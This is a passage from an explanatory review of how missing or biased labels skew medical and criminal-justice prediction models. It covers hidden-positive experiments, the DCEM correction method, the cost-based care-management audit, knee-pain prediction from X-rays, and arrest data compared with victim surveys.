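When a quarter of the positives are hidden, the model that can distinguish the groups stops flagging the second group. The other model still flags everyone, because the first group's correct labels make up for the second group's missing ones. When half are hidden, the other model flags nobody. It is then equally wrong about both groups, so comparing its accuracy across the groups would reveal no problem, even with perfect test labels.

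The evidence from these eleven pairs is weaker than it looks. All six pairs with separability above 0.9 are chest X-rays, and all five below it are skin or eye photographs, so something about X-rays other than their separability could explain the results. The only collection of eye photographs is also the smallest data set, so a real loss of accuracy there would be hard to detect.

Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, avoided this difficulty by using only mammograms. Their model classified breast tissue as dense or not dense. They grouped the images either by scanner manufacturer, which another model could identify perfectly, or at random, so that no model could identify the group. In one group at a time, they relabelled 30% of the patients in the lower of the two dense categories as not dense. The table gives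 sensitivity in the affected group.

| Affected group | Labels intact | Labels damaged, threshold set on correct labels | Labels damaged, threshold set on damaged labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random third of images | 92% | 91% | 83% |
| Fujifilm scanners (3% of images) | 92% | 75% | 73% |
| GE scanners (8%) | 91% | 78% | 73% |
| Hologic scanners (89%) | 92% | 90% | 52% |

The third column supports the explanation above. Damaging the labels of a small, recognisable group cut that group's sensitivity by 13 to 17 percentage points and left other groups' sensitivity almost unchanged. When the affected group was a random third, sensitivity barely fell for any group.

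The last column shows a second way hidden positives can do harm. Stanley and colleagues set the threshold so that the model would flag 10% of the negatives in a validation set, which is data held back to tune the model. If that set also contains dense breasts labelled as not dense, correct flags on them count as false alarms, and the threshold has to rise to keep the rate at 10%. For Hologic scanners, this mattered far more than the damage to the training labels. A hospital that can afford correct labels for only a few hundred patients might therefore do well to use them to choose the threshold.

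### Giving a model the patient's group

A model that receives group membership as an input and learns from damaged labels will reproduce each group's detection rate, as in the two-group hospital example. Removing that input does little for chest X-rays, because the images also reveal age, sex and race. Where removing it does help, it does so because the model applies the better-tested group's pattern to everyone, which is a mistake if the disease looks different in the neglected group.

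Some developers instead try to remove group information from a network's internal representation of each patient. Jones and Glocker (2025) prove in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* that if the test data resemble the training data, removing information that an ordinary model would have used also makes predictions worse. So a developer who scores the model on held-out records that are missing positive labels in the same way will conclude that the removal was harmful, even if it brought the predictions closer to the truth.

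The next method, DCEM, uses group membership to predict who gets tested, but not to predict disease.

### Missing labels compared with missing people

Fairness discussions often focus on groups with too few people in the training data. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, compared that problem with hidden positives on five tabular data sets and two sets of medical images. In some runs they removed part or all of a disadvantaged group from the training data. In others they kept the group but relabelled some or all of its positives as negative. They left the test data unchanged and measured how far the group's sensitivity fell below the other group's. Five of their eight comparisons are shown here, in percentage points.

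| Prediction and disadvantaged group | Separability (AUC) | No damage | Whole group removed | A fifth of positives hidden | All positives hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease on chest X-ray, women | 1.00 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Income above $50,000, women | 0.93 | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| Skin condition, darker skin | 0.89 | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 |
| No reoffending, African Americans | 0.69 | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 |
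| In employment, non-White people | 0.68 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

For chest X-rays, hiding a fifth of women's positive labels did more harm than training on no women at all. The gap barely moved in the last two rows, where the features reveal little about the group. Hidden labels still did harm in the employment data, where sensitivity fell in both groups, as the formula predicts when a model can't tell the groups apart. When Ceccon and colleagues deleted the features that best revealed the group, one at a time, hidden positives widened the gap less.

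They also suggest that if a fifth of a group's positive labels are missing, the group may be better off left out of the training data. The gap was smaller without the group in six of the eight comparisons, but in five of those six, the difference was smaller than its standard deviation across ten repetitions. In the sixth, which compared unmarried with married people, removing the group narrowed the gap even when all the labels were intact. Removing a group also discards the only data that could show whether the disease looks different in that group.

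### Fairness measures that improve while the model gets worse

All these experiments use the original labels to score the models, which a hospital with missing labels can't do. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, measured what happens when the test labels are damaged too. In segmentation, a model marks which pixels belong to an object, such as a tumour or a face, and the label is a hand-drawn outline. The researchers took 30,000 pictures of faces and shrank the outlines for a chosen share of the women. They scored each model by overlap, which is the area shared by the model's outline and the label, divided by the total area they cover together.

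Increasing the share of damaged outlines from 50% to 75% narrowed the gap between men and women from 11.4 to 10.0 percentage points when measured on the damaged labels, but widened it from 5.5 to 17.0 when measured on the original labels.

Suppose, for example, that a correct outline contains 100 pixels and a shrunken one contains 80 of them, so the two overlap by 80%. Suppose also that the model always gets men right.

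| | Half of women's outlines shrunken | Three quarters shrunken |
|---|---|---|
| What the model draws for women | Correct outline | Shrunken outline |
| Overlap with damaged labels | 90% | 95% |
| Overlap with correct labels | 100% | 80% |
| Gap measured on damaged labels | 10 points | 5 points |
| True gap | 0 points | 20 points |

Once most of the outlines are shrunken, the model copies them and agrees with the labels more often, so a developer who chose the model with the smaller measured gap would choose the worse one.

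A developer also can't correct the measured gap by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. The measured gap was too large at 50% damage and too small at 75%. When Parikh and colleagues enlarged half of the women's outlines instead of shrinking them, the measured gap was again too large, at 8.3 points when the true gap was 1.7.

They also tried to detect the damage without any correct labels. Their audit trains models on part of the data and counts the pixels in the rest where a model confidently disagrees with the label. As the share of shrunken outlines went from zero to 25% and then 50%, the disagreement rate for women rose from 3.1% to 9.3% and then 15.0%, while the rate for men stayed around 3%. The signal weakened when all the women's outlines were shrunken, because the models had learned to draw them that way. The audit therefore works best when a group's labels are inconsistent, and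 it would find no disagreement for a group whose disease doctors always overlook.

### Filling in the labels of untested people

One correction that researchers have tried on such data is Disparate Censorship Expectation-Maximization (DCEM), Chang and Wiens's four-step procedure for disparate censorship. It needs data that show who was tested. It assumes that labels are missing at random and that people with the same recorded features have the same risk, whatever their group.

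1. Train a model on tested people only. Its output *r* is each person's predicted risk, based on the features without the group.
2. Train a second model on everyone to predict the chance *e* of getting a test, based on the features and the group. This model then stays fixed.
3. Give everyone a provisional label *q*. For tested people, *q* is the test result. For untested people, it is the current predicted risk *r*, so someone with a 30% risk gets a label of 0.3.
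4. Retrain the risk model on everyone using the provisional labels, then go back to step 3. Stop when the model no longer improves.

The retraining in step 4 minimises a loss, which is a number that measures how badly the predictions fit. The standard loss for a label *q* and a prediction *p* is cross-entropy:

ℓ(*q*, *p*) = −*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*).

DCEM adds a second term and minimises the sum over all people of

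ℓ(*q*, *r*) + *q* × ℓ(Ỹ, *r* × *e*).

The first term pulls the predicted risk towards the provisional label. The second compares the recorded label Ỹ with *r* × *e*, the chance that the person is sick and gets tested, and so has a recorded positive.

For an untested person, Ỹ is 0, so the second term becomes −*q* log(1 − *re*). This term shrinks as *r* falls, and it shrinks faster when *e* is high. If the provisional label is 0.5 and we minimise the loss for this person alone, the predicted risk depends on the chance of a test as follows.

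| Chance of a test | New predicted risk |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 49% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 90% | 35% |

Treating untested people as negative makes risk look too low in groups that doctors rarely test, compared with groups they test often. Chang and Wiens designed the loss to counteract this by lowering the estimates for people who were likely to get a test. When the chance of a test is zero, nothing changes, so the method learns nothing about kinds of patients nobody tests.

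The push is meant to improve the ranking, because under the method's own assumption, going untested is not evidence of whether someone is ill. The loss also counts each tested positive twice, once in each term. If 20% of the tested people with certain features are sick, the loss for those tested people is lowest at a predicted risk of 33%. A hospital could use DCEM to decide whom to test first, but it would have to recalibrate the output before telling patients their risk.

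### How DCEM compared with simpler methods

Chang and Wiens first simulated patients with two features and a wavy boundary between sick and healthy, using 20,000 patients each for training, validation and testing. In the setting they highlight, a quarter of all patients are sick and doctors test a quarter. Patients in one group are twice as likely to be sick as those in the other and half as likely to be tested, the harmful combination from the 2022 study. They repeated the experiment with different versions of the boundary.

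To compare groups, they drew a ROC curve for each one. The curve plots sensitivity against the share of healthy people flagged as the threshold changes. The ROC gap is the area between the two curves, and a gap of zero means the model ranks patients equally well in both groups.

The simplest alternative to DCEM, training on tested people only, ranked patients best in the typical case, with a median AUC of 0.815. The median was 0.787 for DCEM and 0.657 for a model that treated untested people as negative. DCEM was more reliable across the different boundaries, with a lowest AUC of 0.768, compared with 0.623 for training on tested people only. DCEM also had the smallest median ROC gap, at 0.030. SELF, a method that filters out labels that look wrong, was next at 0.034, but its median AUC was only 0.677.

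Training on tested people can do badly in this simulation because the doctors follow a fairly sharp rule about whom to test. Some kinds of patient are hardly ever tested, so the model's predictions for them rest on very little data. The simulation meets the missing-at-random assumption, so training on tested people would give the right answer with unlimited data.

DCEM's advantage disappears in several other settings. Every method leaves a large gap between groups when doctors test very few people, and training only on tested people is good enough when doctors test most people. If doctors test the sicker group more, DCEM still leaves a smaller gap than treating untested people as negative, but it no longer beats the other methods. Among models with an AUC above 0.875, DCEM and training only on tested people had similar gaps.

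The second test used intensive-care records of 5,301 Black and White patients, with 13 features such as age, breathing rate and blood pressure. The task was to predict who would develop sepsis within eight hours. About 90% of the patients had received a blood culture, so Chang and Wiens treated the recorded labels as true. They then hid positive labels with an artificial testing rule based on breathing rate and blood pressure, using eleven weightings of the two.

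In the highlighted setting, one group was 1.5 times as likely to get a test. DCEM had a median AUC of 0.620, close to the 0.633 of a model trained on the true labels. The best alternative reached 0.593. It adapted DragonNet, a network for estimating causal effects, to adjust each prediction by the estimated effect of race on testing.

Three of the eight alternatives had smaller ROC gaps than DCEM's 0.105. DragonNet's gap was 0.088, and group peer loss, which assumes a constant error rate within each group, had a gap of 0.070. A model trained on only one of the groups had a gap of 0.082, but its AUC of 0.342 is far worse than guessing, so it was almost equally bad for both groups. Many methods, including DCEM, had smaller gaps than the model trained on the true labels. A small gap is therefore poor evidence that a method has recovered the missing positives.

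An AUC of 0.633 with every label intact also means that the features predict sepsis only weakly. That leaves a narrow range in which to compare methods, and the test set had only about 1,060 patients.

### Later evidence on the alternatives

In 2026, Parikh and colleagues compared corrections on images, leaving out DCEM but testing several of the same general approaches. With half of the women's face outlines shrunken, ordinary training left a true gap of 5.5 points. Penalising differences between the groups' error rates left 5.7, hiding group information from the network left 5.5 to 6.7, and two standard methods for noisy labels left 5.8 and 6.6. On skin lesions, some of these methods cut the gap from 19.6 points to between 13 and 15.

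The researchers' own method reduced the gap to 0.5 points for the faces and about 7 for the lesions. During training, it gives the network each person's group so the network can learn how annotators outlined each group. For predictions, the method treats everyone as a member of the group with the better labels. With all the women's outlines shrunk, it reduced the gap from 21.0 to 8.9 points.

The method requires someone to know which group has the better labels. An automatic version instead picks the group that the network fits more easily early in training, but that group may just be easier to outline. When half of the outlines were shrunken, this version left a gap of 4.2 points. The method also can't correct a fault that both groups' labels share. In the two-group hospital example, treating everyone as a member of the first group would give both groups a predicted risk of 10%, when the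 true risk is 20%.

Training only on tested people worked best in Chang and Wiens's simulation, but it has since had problems on real data. Schubert and colleagues explain why it can fail for models that read electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. If a patient's recording looks normal but a doctor orders a heart-attack test anyway, the doctor probably had another reason to worry. Among tested patients, a normal recording can therefore be associated with higher risk. A model that learns this will give high risk scores to untested patients with normal recordings, most of whom are fine. DCEM would have the same problem at the start, because its first provisional labels for untested people come from a model trained on tested ones.

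### What depends on the researcher's rule

None of the simulations by Chang and Wiens could have revealed this failure, because their simulated doctors used no information that the model lacked. Even in the sepsis data, the rule for who got tested used two measurements that were both among the model's 13 features. A harder experiment would add a third measurement to the rule and withhold it from the model. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues did something similar when they deliberately violated the assumptions of their hidden Markov model.

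The rule for hiding labels can determine which method performs best. Jones and Glocker argue that the same training data are always compatible with opposing accounts of how they arose, and that a correction suited to one account may be wrong for another. Jones and colleagues hid positive labels at random within a group, which matches the constant detection rate that the simplest positive-unlabelled methods assume. Stanley and colleagues changed labels only for patients in the category next to the boundary, reasoning that people are more likely to mislabel ambiguous cases. Doctors may miss cases for reasons that neither rule reproduces.

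More fundamentally, researchers can hide only cases that somebody has already found. If doctors never recognise a heart condition in patients whose only symptom is tiredness, no such patient has a positive label to delete. The hidden cases resemble the ones that remain visible, so they are easier to recover than cases that doctors overlooked because those cases looked different. The sepsis patients, for example, were all in intensive care, where doctors had already taken their illness seriously.

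The trusted labels may also have gaps. Jones and colleagues acknowledged that some of their data sets might already contain missed diagnoses, but expected these to have less effect than the 25% they hid. One of those data sets was CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays labeled from radiologists' written reports. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) compares labels of this kind with a new reading of 500 CheXpert images by five radiologists.

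| Finding | Present on rereading | Never mentioned in the original report |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 151 | 102 (68%) |
| Collapsed lung tissue | 153 | 80 (52%) |
| Fluid around the lungs | 104 | 20 (19%) |

For two of the three findings, the original reports left out far more than 25% of the cases. These omissions probably affected the 2023 experiment less than the figures suggest, because its models only had to separate diseased from healthy patients, and an image with an unmentioned enlarged heart may still have counted as diseased for another reason. But in an experiment on enlarged hearts that used the reports as its standard, a model that correctly found one of the 102 would be marked wrong.

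## Health-care audits that compare the label with a second measure

Researchers who hide known labels can hide only cases that somebody found. To learn what real records leave out, they need other information about the same people, preferably a measure that past care affected less. An audit can use this information even if nobody knows the true outcomes.

Suppose a hospital offers extra nursing to everyone with a risk score of 80 or more. If Black patients who score 80 have worse diabetes than White patients who score 80, a Black patient has to be sicker to get the same nursing. Let *R* be the score and *H* the second measure, such as a blood test. The audit checks whether the average of *H* is the same in both groups at each score *r*:

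E(*H* | *R* = *r*, *A* = *a*) = E(*H* | *R* = *r*, *A* = *b*).

The auditor compares groups at the same score because a group can be sicker overall and still be treated fairly, as long as its scores are higher too. This is much the same condition as sufficiency, which Mhasawade and colleagues studied, but the auditor checks it against a measure that the developer didn't train the model to predict.

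### A score that predicted cost accurately

Many American hospitals run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues audited a commercial score that hospitals used to choose patients for these programmes. Outside auditors can usually see only a commercial algorithm's outputs, but these researchers also had its inputs and knew which outcome it predicted.

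The study included 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The score used the previous year's insurance claims but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

| | Black patients | White patients |
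|---|---|---|
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Yearly cost, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Yearly cost, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |

Black patients had about a quarter more chronic conditions than White patients with the same score. They also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function. Yet their care cost about the same, and the developers had trained the score to predict cost. The score was therefore well calibrated for both groups when measured against cost, its own label.

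The two results are consistent because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They suggest several reasons, including discrimination, distrust of doctors, and difficulties with transport, work and childcare that keep poorer patients from appointments.

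For example, suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of spending on a White patient and $1,600 on a Black patient. A White patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five both cost $8,000, so a perfect cost model gives them the same score. If the programme admits everyone with a predicted cost of at least $8,000, a Black patient with four conditions misses the cutoff by $1,600. A better cost-prediction algorithm can't fix this, because the model already predicts cost perfectly.

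To measure the effect of the error, the researchers simulated replacing the healthiest White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the cutoff at the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. A retrained score would probably achieve a smaller change, because it would have to predict patients' illnesses, while the simulation used the illnesses they turned out to have.

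### Retraining the score on other outcomes

The researchers then trained three models on the same kind of data, each to predict a different outcome. One outcome, avoidable cost, is spending on emergency visits and hospital stays. The table shows how much of each outcome was accounted for by the 3% of patients each model ranked highest, and how many of those patients were Black.

| Outcome the model predicts | Total cost | Avoidable cost | Chronic conditions | Black patients in top 3% |
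|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The avoidable-cost figures differ by about three percentage points across the models, while the Black share of the selected patients nearly doubles between the first row and the last. A developer who looked only at the avoidable-cost column would see little reason to prefer one model over another.

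Cost was an understandable choice of target, since the programmes are partly meant to save money and the Society of Actuaries also used cost to compare ten leading algorithms. But Obermeyer and colleagues point out that care management doesn't reduce costs overall. It mainly prevents medical crises, which makes avoidable cost or illness a more natural target. All these targets rely on the untested assumption that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most from the programme.

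Doctors made the final decision on most enrolments, but they corrected little of the error. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. The share would have been 18.3% if patients had been chosen at random among those with similar scores, and 26.9% if those with the worst predicted health at each score had been chosen.

After their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. At equal scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients. The two teams then replaced the cost label with an index that combined cost and health, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Some of this improvement was to be expected, because the new label included health and the result was also measured by health. Still, it shows that the manufacturer could remove most of the gap without changing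 the inputs or the training method.

The researchers planned to work unpaid with the manufacturer on a version it could use in practice. They also offered free help to others who wanted to remove bias from health-care algorithms, according to *Research Insights*, published by NIHCM, the foundation that funded the study.

### Testing whether a model predicts the wrong thing

The cost audit depended on somebody suspecting that cost did not track illness. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a statistical test that developers could run before using a model. The term "discriminant validity" comes from psychology, where a depression questionnaire, for example, should not measure anxiety better than it measures depression.

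The developer lists one or more acceptable outcomes, *Y*<sub>1</sub> to *Y*<sub>*M*</sub>, and one rival outcome *B* that the model should not be predicting. *B* could be another illness, or a patient's race. With *f*(*X*) as the model's prediction and ℓ as a loss that measures its error, the model has discriminant validity if

E[ℓ(*B*, *f*(*X*))] > E[ℓ(*Y*<sub>*j*</sub>, *f*(*X*))] for every *j*.

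The model must predict every acceptable outcome better than it predicts the rival. Coston recalibrates the predictions separately for each outcome before comparing the losses, so that the result reflects how well the model predicts rather than how common each outcome is.

The test is designed to withhold approval with high probability if the model predicts the rival at least as well as one of the acceptable outcomes. A valid model may also fail to get approval if there are too few data to show that it is valid. In an admissions example, the test established discriminant validity with respect to gender but not race, which leaves open whether the model was mainly predicting race.

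For the care-management score, a developer could list chronic illness as the acceptable outcome and high spending as the rival. A hospital worried about undertesting could use "received a test" as the rival. But if the hospital's only acceptable outcome is a recorded diagnosis, the audit can't show whether the model finds sick people whom doctors overlooked, because people without a diagnosis are counted as healthy.

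### Asking patients how much their knees hurt

The second measure can sometimes replace the label. Radiologists grade knee arthritis from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which researchers developed decades ago in White British populations. Black patients report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain may come from causes outside the knee, such as stress, or the grade may leave out damage that an X-ray does show.

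Pierson and colleagues (2021) tested the second explanation by training a neural network to predict the patient's own pain score from the X-ray, instead of the usual target, the radiologist's grade. They trained and developed the model on 25,049 observations from 2,877 people and evaluated it on 11,320 observations from another 1,295 people. The study's researchers had asked every participant about pain, so the label didn't depend on whether a doctor had taken the complaint seriously.

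The table shows the gap in average pain between groups, on a 100-point scale, before and after adjusting for how severe the arthritis looked.

| Groups compared | No adjustment | Adjusted for radiologist's grade | Adjusted for network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 |
| Incomes below and above $50,000 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 |

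The grade accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain and the network's score for 43%. The score also predicted pain within each racial group, so it can't only be detecting race. But part of the 43% could still come from the network recognising Black patients' X-rays and predicting more pain for them.

In another experiment, they retrained the network without any Black patients, so it couldn't learn that Black patients report more pain. It still reduced the gap by about a fifth, 2.3 times as much as the grade did. Networks trained on equally large but diverse samples reduced it 4.9 times as much as the grade. The additional reduction may come from detecting kinds of damage that are more common in Black patients or from recognising race, and this comparison can't separate the two.

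The choice of measure could affect treatment. If surgeons considered patients with both severe pain and severe arthritis, 11% of Black patients' knees would qualify when arthritis was measured by the grade, and 22% when it was measured by the network's score. The study did not show that the additional patients would benefit from surgery. The network's score explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade, and the researchers couldn't determine which features of the knee the network used.

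### Comparing the tests that similar patients receive

An auditor can also examine the decision to test. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues studied 336,824 emergency visits in Boston and 541,310 in Michigan. Before matching, White patients in Boston were 9.1 percentage points more likely than Black patients to have a complete blood count, a routine test. After matching on age, sex, main complaint and triage score, the difference was 1.7 points.

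| Test | White minus Black testing rate, Boston | White minus Black testing rate, Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 1.7 points | 2.0 points |
| Metabolic panel | 1.5 points | 1.9 points |
| Blood culture | 0.9 points | 0.7 points |
| Troponin | −2.1 points | −2.2 points |

The two hospitals' results are similar, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the differences are much smaller than in the two-group example, where doctors tested one group half as often as the other. In Boston, matched Black patients were about 8% less likely than White patients to have a blood culture. If the missing tests were spread evenly over infected and uninfected patients, a model trained on the results would understate Black patients' risk by about 8%. The error would be larger if the missing tests were mostly among infected patients.

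Matching on triage scores could also hide part of the problem if nurses give Black patients less urgent scores for the same illness, because a Black patient would then be matched with a White patient who is less ill. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the analysis without triage scores, which is reassuring. However, they could not match on everything doctors saw, and White patients were still more likely to be admitted to hospital, which brings more tests.

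The researchers say the differences could reflect too little testing of one group or too much of the other. For instance, Black patients' higher rate of troponin tests might mean doctors were catching more heart attacks or ordering more unnecessary tests. Determining which is true requires comparing outcomes for similar patients when some doctors test and others don't, as in studies of emergency heart testing.

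### A dispute about chest X-rays

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained neural networks on three large public collections totalling 707,626 images. They defined underdiagnosis as the share of patients with a recorded disease whom the model labelled "no finding". In the Boston collection, this rate was higher for women, people under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid. Patients in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women, often had even higher rates.

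The same groups had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argued that random errors would have raised both the false-alarm and underdiagnosis rates, so the models must be selectively classifying these patients as healthy. The pattern differed in a collection from a research hospital that admits patients for the diseases it studies. There, men and people over 80 had the highest underdiagnosis rates, although the estimate for people over 80 rests on few images.

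Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker, in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (2022), replied that groups may also differ in how common disease is and how good their labels are, either of which complicates the result. If a group has less disease, a good model will tend to give its members lower scores. Lowering all their scores by the same amount leaves their ranking unchanged, but fewer people reach the threshold, so the model misses more sick people and raises fewer false alarms, as in the 2021 study.

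Poor labels can do the same. In two of the three collections, software created the labels by reading radiologists' reports and marking each disease as positive, negative, uncertain or not mentioned. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues followed common practice and counted everything except "positive" as negative. A patient whose report mentions no disease therefore counts as healthy, even if the radiologist was only asked to check the position of a tube. If radiologists leave out more diseases when reporting on one group, a model that can recognise the group will learn to give it lower scores, as in the experiments with hidden labels.

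Unlike the cost audit, this study has no second measure. It scores the models against the same kind of labels that trained them, so the underdiagnosis rate leaves out patients whose disease no report mentions. Its authors acknowledge that the labels may already contain the bias. The results show that the models treat groups differently, but not how much of the difference comes from disease, radiologists or the models.

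### Ranking patients and choosing a threshold

Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) asked in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* whether such gaps arise because models rank patients badly or because they use one threshold for everybody. They tested 117 chest X-ray models, covering 13 findings and nine image encoders (networks that turn an image into a list of numbers). Two hospitals, in Boston and at Stanford, had recorded patients' race.

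| Number of the 117 models with a significant racial difference | Boston | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0 | 0 |
| Sensitivity | 0 | 0 |
| False alarms | 107 | 54 |

In the typical model, the share of X-rays without the finding that raised a false alarm differed by 12 percentage points between the highest and lowest groups in Boston, and by 6 points at Stanford. When Lotfinia and colleagues combined patients from all hospitals, 40 models had a significant racial difference in AUC. None did within a single hospital, so at least some of the apparent differences between races may have been differences between hospitals.

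Age and the angle of the X-ray explained only part of the gap in false alarms. The gap remained significant in 88 models when the researchers compared patients within the same hospital, age band and type of view. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports a disparity in other models too, with a gap in underdiagnosis of around 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

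Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that hospitals examine the threshold for each group before retraining a model. This makes sense if the labels are correct. But they too counted unmentioned findings as absent, and missing labels could produce the same results.

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 patients, including 200 with a finding. In both groups, a model detects 80% of the patients with the finding and wrongly flags 10% of those without it. Radiologists mention every case in the first group but only half the cases in the second, where the unmentioned cases look like the mentioned ones.

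| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as having the finding | 200 | 100 |
| Recorded as not having it | 800 | 900 |
| Of these, flagged by the model | 80 | 160 |
| Apparent false-alarm rate | 10% | 18% |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 80% |

The model works equally well in both groups, but it appears to produce eight more false alarms per 100 patients in the second. Of the 160 alarms counted as false in that group, 80 are correct. If the model's true AUC is 0.93, its apparent AUC in the second group would be about 0.88. The study could easily miss a drop of that size, since a racial difference in AUC typically had to exceed 0.082 in Boston or 0.065 at Stanford to be significant, even before the correction for testing many models. Lotfinia and colleagues warn that a nonsignificant difference is not evidence of equal performance.

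If radiologists overlook more cases in the second group, a hospital that raised that group's threshold to remove these false alarms would miss even more of its sick people. To rule this out, radiologists would need to reread a sample of X-rays from each group, including ones whose reports mention nothing.

### Family histories that nobody wrote down

Neglect can also leave gaps in a model's features. A family history of cancer raises a person's risk, but it only helps a model if somebody records it. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) found that recorded family history was less informative for predicting colorectal cancer in Black participants than in White ones, and that a model that ignored race underestimated Black participants' risk. Adding race to the model improved its predictions for Black participants and placed more of them in the high-risk group.

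This seems to contradict the two-group example, where giving the model each patient's group made the predictions unequal, but the two cases differ in which data are missing. Suppose 20% of people in each of two equally large groups have a family history of cancer, which raises their cancer risk from 2% to 6%. The records show everyone's cancers but only half of the second group's family histories.

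| People with no recorded family history | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| True risk | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Predicted without the group | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Predicted with the group | 2.0% | 2.4% |

The second group's true risk is higher because one in nine of its members has a family history that nobody recorded. A model given group membership can learn this from the cancers in the data. If half of the group's cancers were missing instead, the same model would underestimate its members' risk. So before deciding whether to include race, a developer needs to know whether the gaps are in the features or the labels. Many medical records have gaps in both.

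### When the second measure has the same gaps

Every audit relies on a second measure that neglect has affected less than the label. The cost audit counted only diagnosed conditions, but if doctors miss more conditions in Black patients, the true gap is even larger than the audit found, so its finding still stands.

The finding would be wrong only if doctors recorded illness more completely in Black patients than in White patients. At the 97th percentile, equally ill patients would show the measured gap if doctors recorded 79 conditions in White patients for every 100 in Black patients. This is possible, since Black patients had more emergency visits and hospital stays, where doctors could diagnose them. But they had fewer outpatient visits, and worse blood pressure and blood sugar at the same score. Those measurements don't depend on whether a doctor entered a diagnosis code, although someone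 still has to order a blood test.

Patients' reports of pain don't rely on a doctor's judgement, but pain depends on more than the knee, and people may describe the same pain differently.

An audit that finds no gap is harder to trust than one that finds a gap. Suppose a hospital checks its diagnosis-based score against prescriptions. Undiagnosed patients have no prescriptions either, so both groups could have the same number of prescriptions at every score even if one group has many more untreated people.

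## Crime and city records checked against surveys and inspections

A second measure is most informative if the people who produced it had no part in making the first record. Researchers can sometimes find such a measure for police files and city complaint logs. For example, survey interviewers ask about crimes that people never reported to the police, and inspectors rate streets that nobody complained about.

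### From an offence to an arrest

In decisions such as bail, courts use scores meant to predict whether a person will commit another crime, but developers usually train these scores on re-arrests. An offence becomes a positive label only if someone reports it to the police or an officer sees it, and the police then record it, identify a suspect and make an arrest.

According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims and witnesses report about 80% of the crimes that police learn about, and officers on the scene detect about 6%. The paper also cites research finding that police in Kensington tended to reject complaints from White working-class residents, while people in racially mixed communities were less willing to complain. Both groups end up with too few recorded crimes, and no one can tell from the records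 whether police rejected complaints or residents never made them.

The losses multiply. The first column of figures below comes from a 2018 American victim survey cited in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021). The second comes from *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021), which uses police records from 16 American states for 2007 to 2016.

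| Offence | Share that reaches the police | Share of those leading to an arrest | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggravated assault | 61% | 50% | 31% |
| Simple assault | 38% | 50% | 19% |
| Robbery | 63% | 24% | 15% |
| Rape | 25% | 24% | 6% |

The last column gives rough detection rates because the two sources cover different years and places, and the survey's 25% includes other sexual assaults. Even so, re-arrest data would include a far smaller share of rapes than of aggravated assaults. Fogliato and colleagues warn that a model trained on re-arrests could therefore underestimate the risk that sex offenders pose.

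Arrest labels can also be false positives, because police sometimes arrest the wrong person. In the medical examples, every recorded positive was a real case. More patrols also lead to more arrests for the same behaviour when officers have to look for an offence to find it, and racial minorities in the United States face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences. The same neighbourhood can have too many drug arrests and too few arrests for assaults on its residents.

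### Arrests for violent crime

Because of such problems, researchers often check risk scores against arrests for violent crime only. Police have less discretion over these arrests, and the racial mix of the people they arrest roughly matches how victims describe offenders in surveys. Fogliato and colleagues tested this reasoning on about 3.5 million violent incidents, each with one victim and one offender, both listed as Black or White.

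Police made an arrest in 56% of incidents with a White offender and 42% of those with a Black offender. The gap was wide for robbery (36% against 19%) and aggravated assault (62% against 44%), but small for murder (73% against 67%) and rape (27% against 25%).

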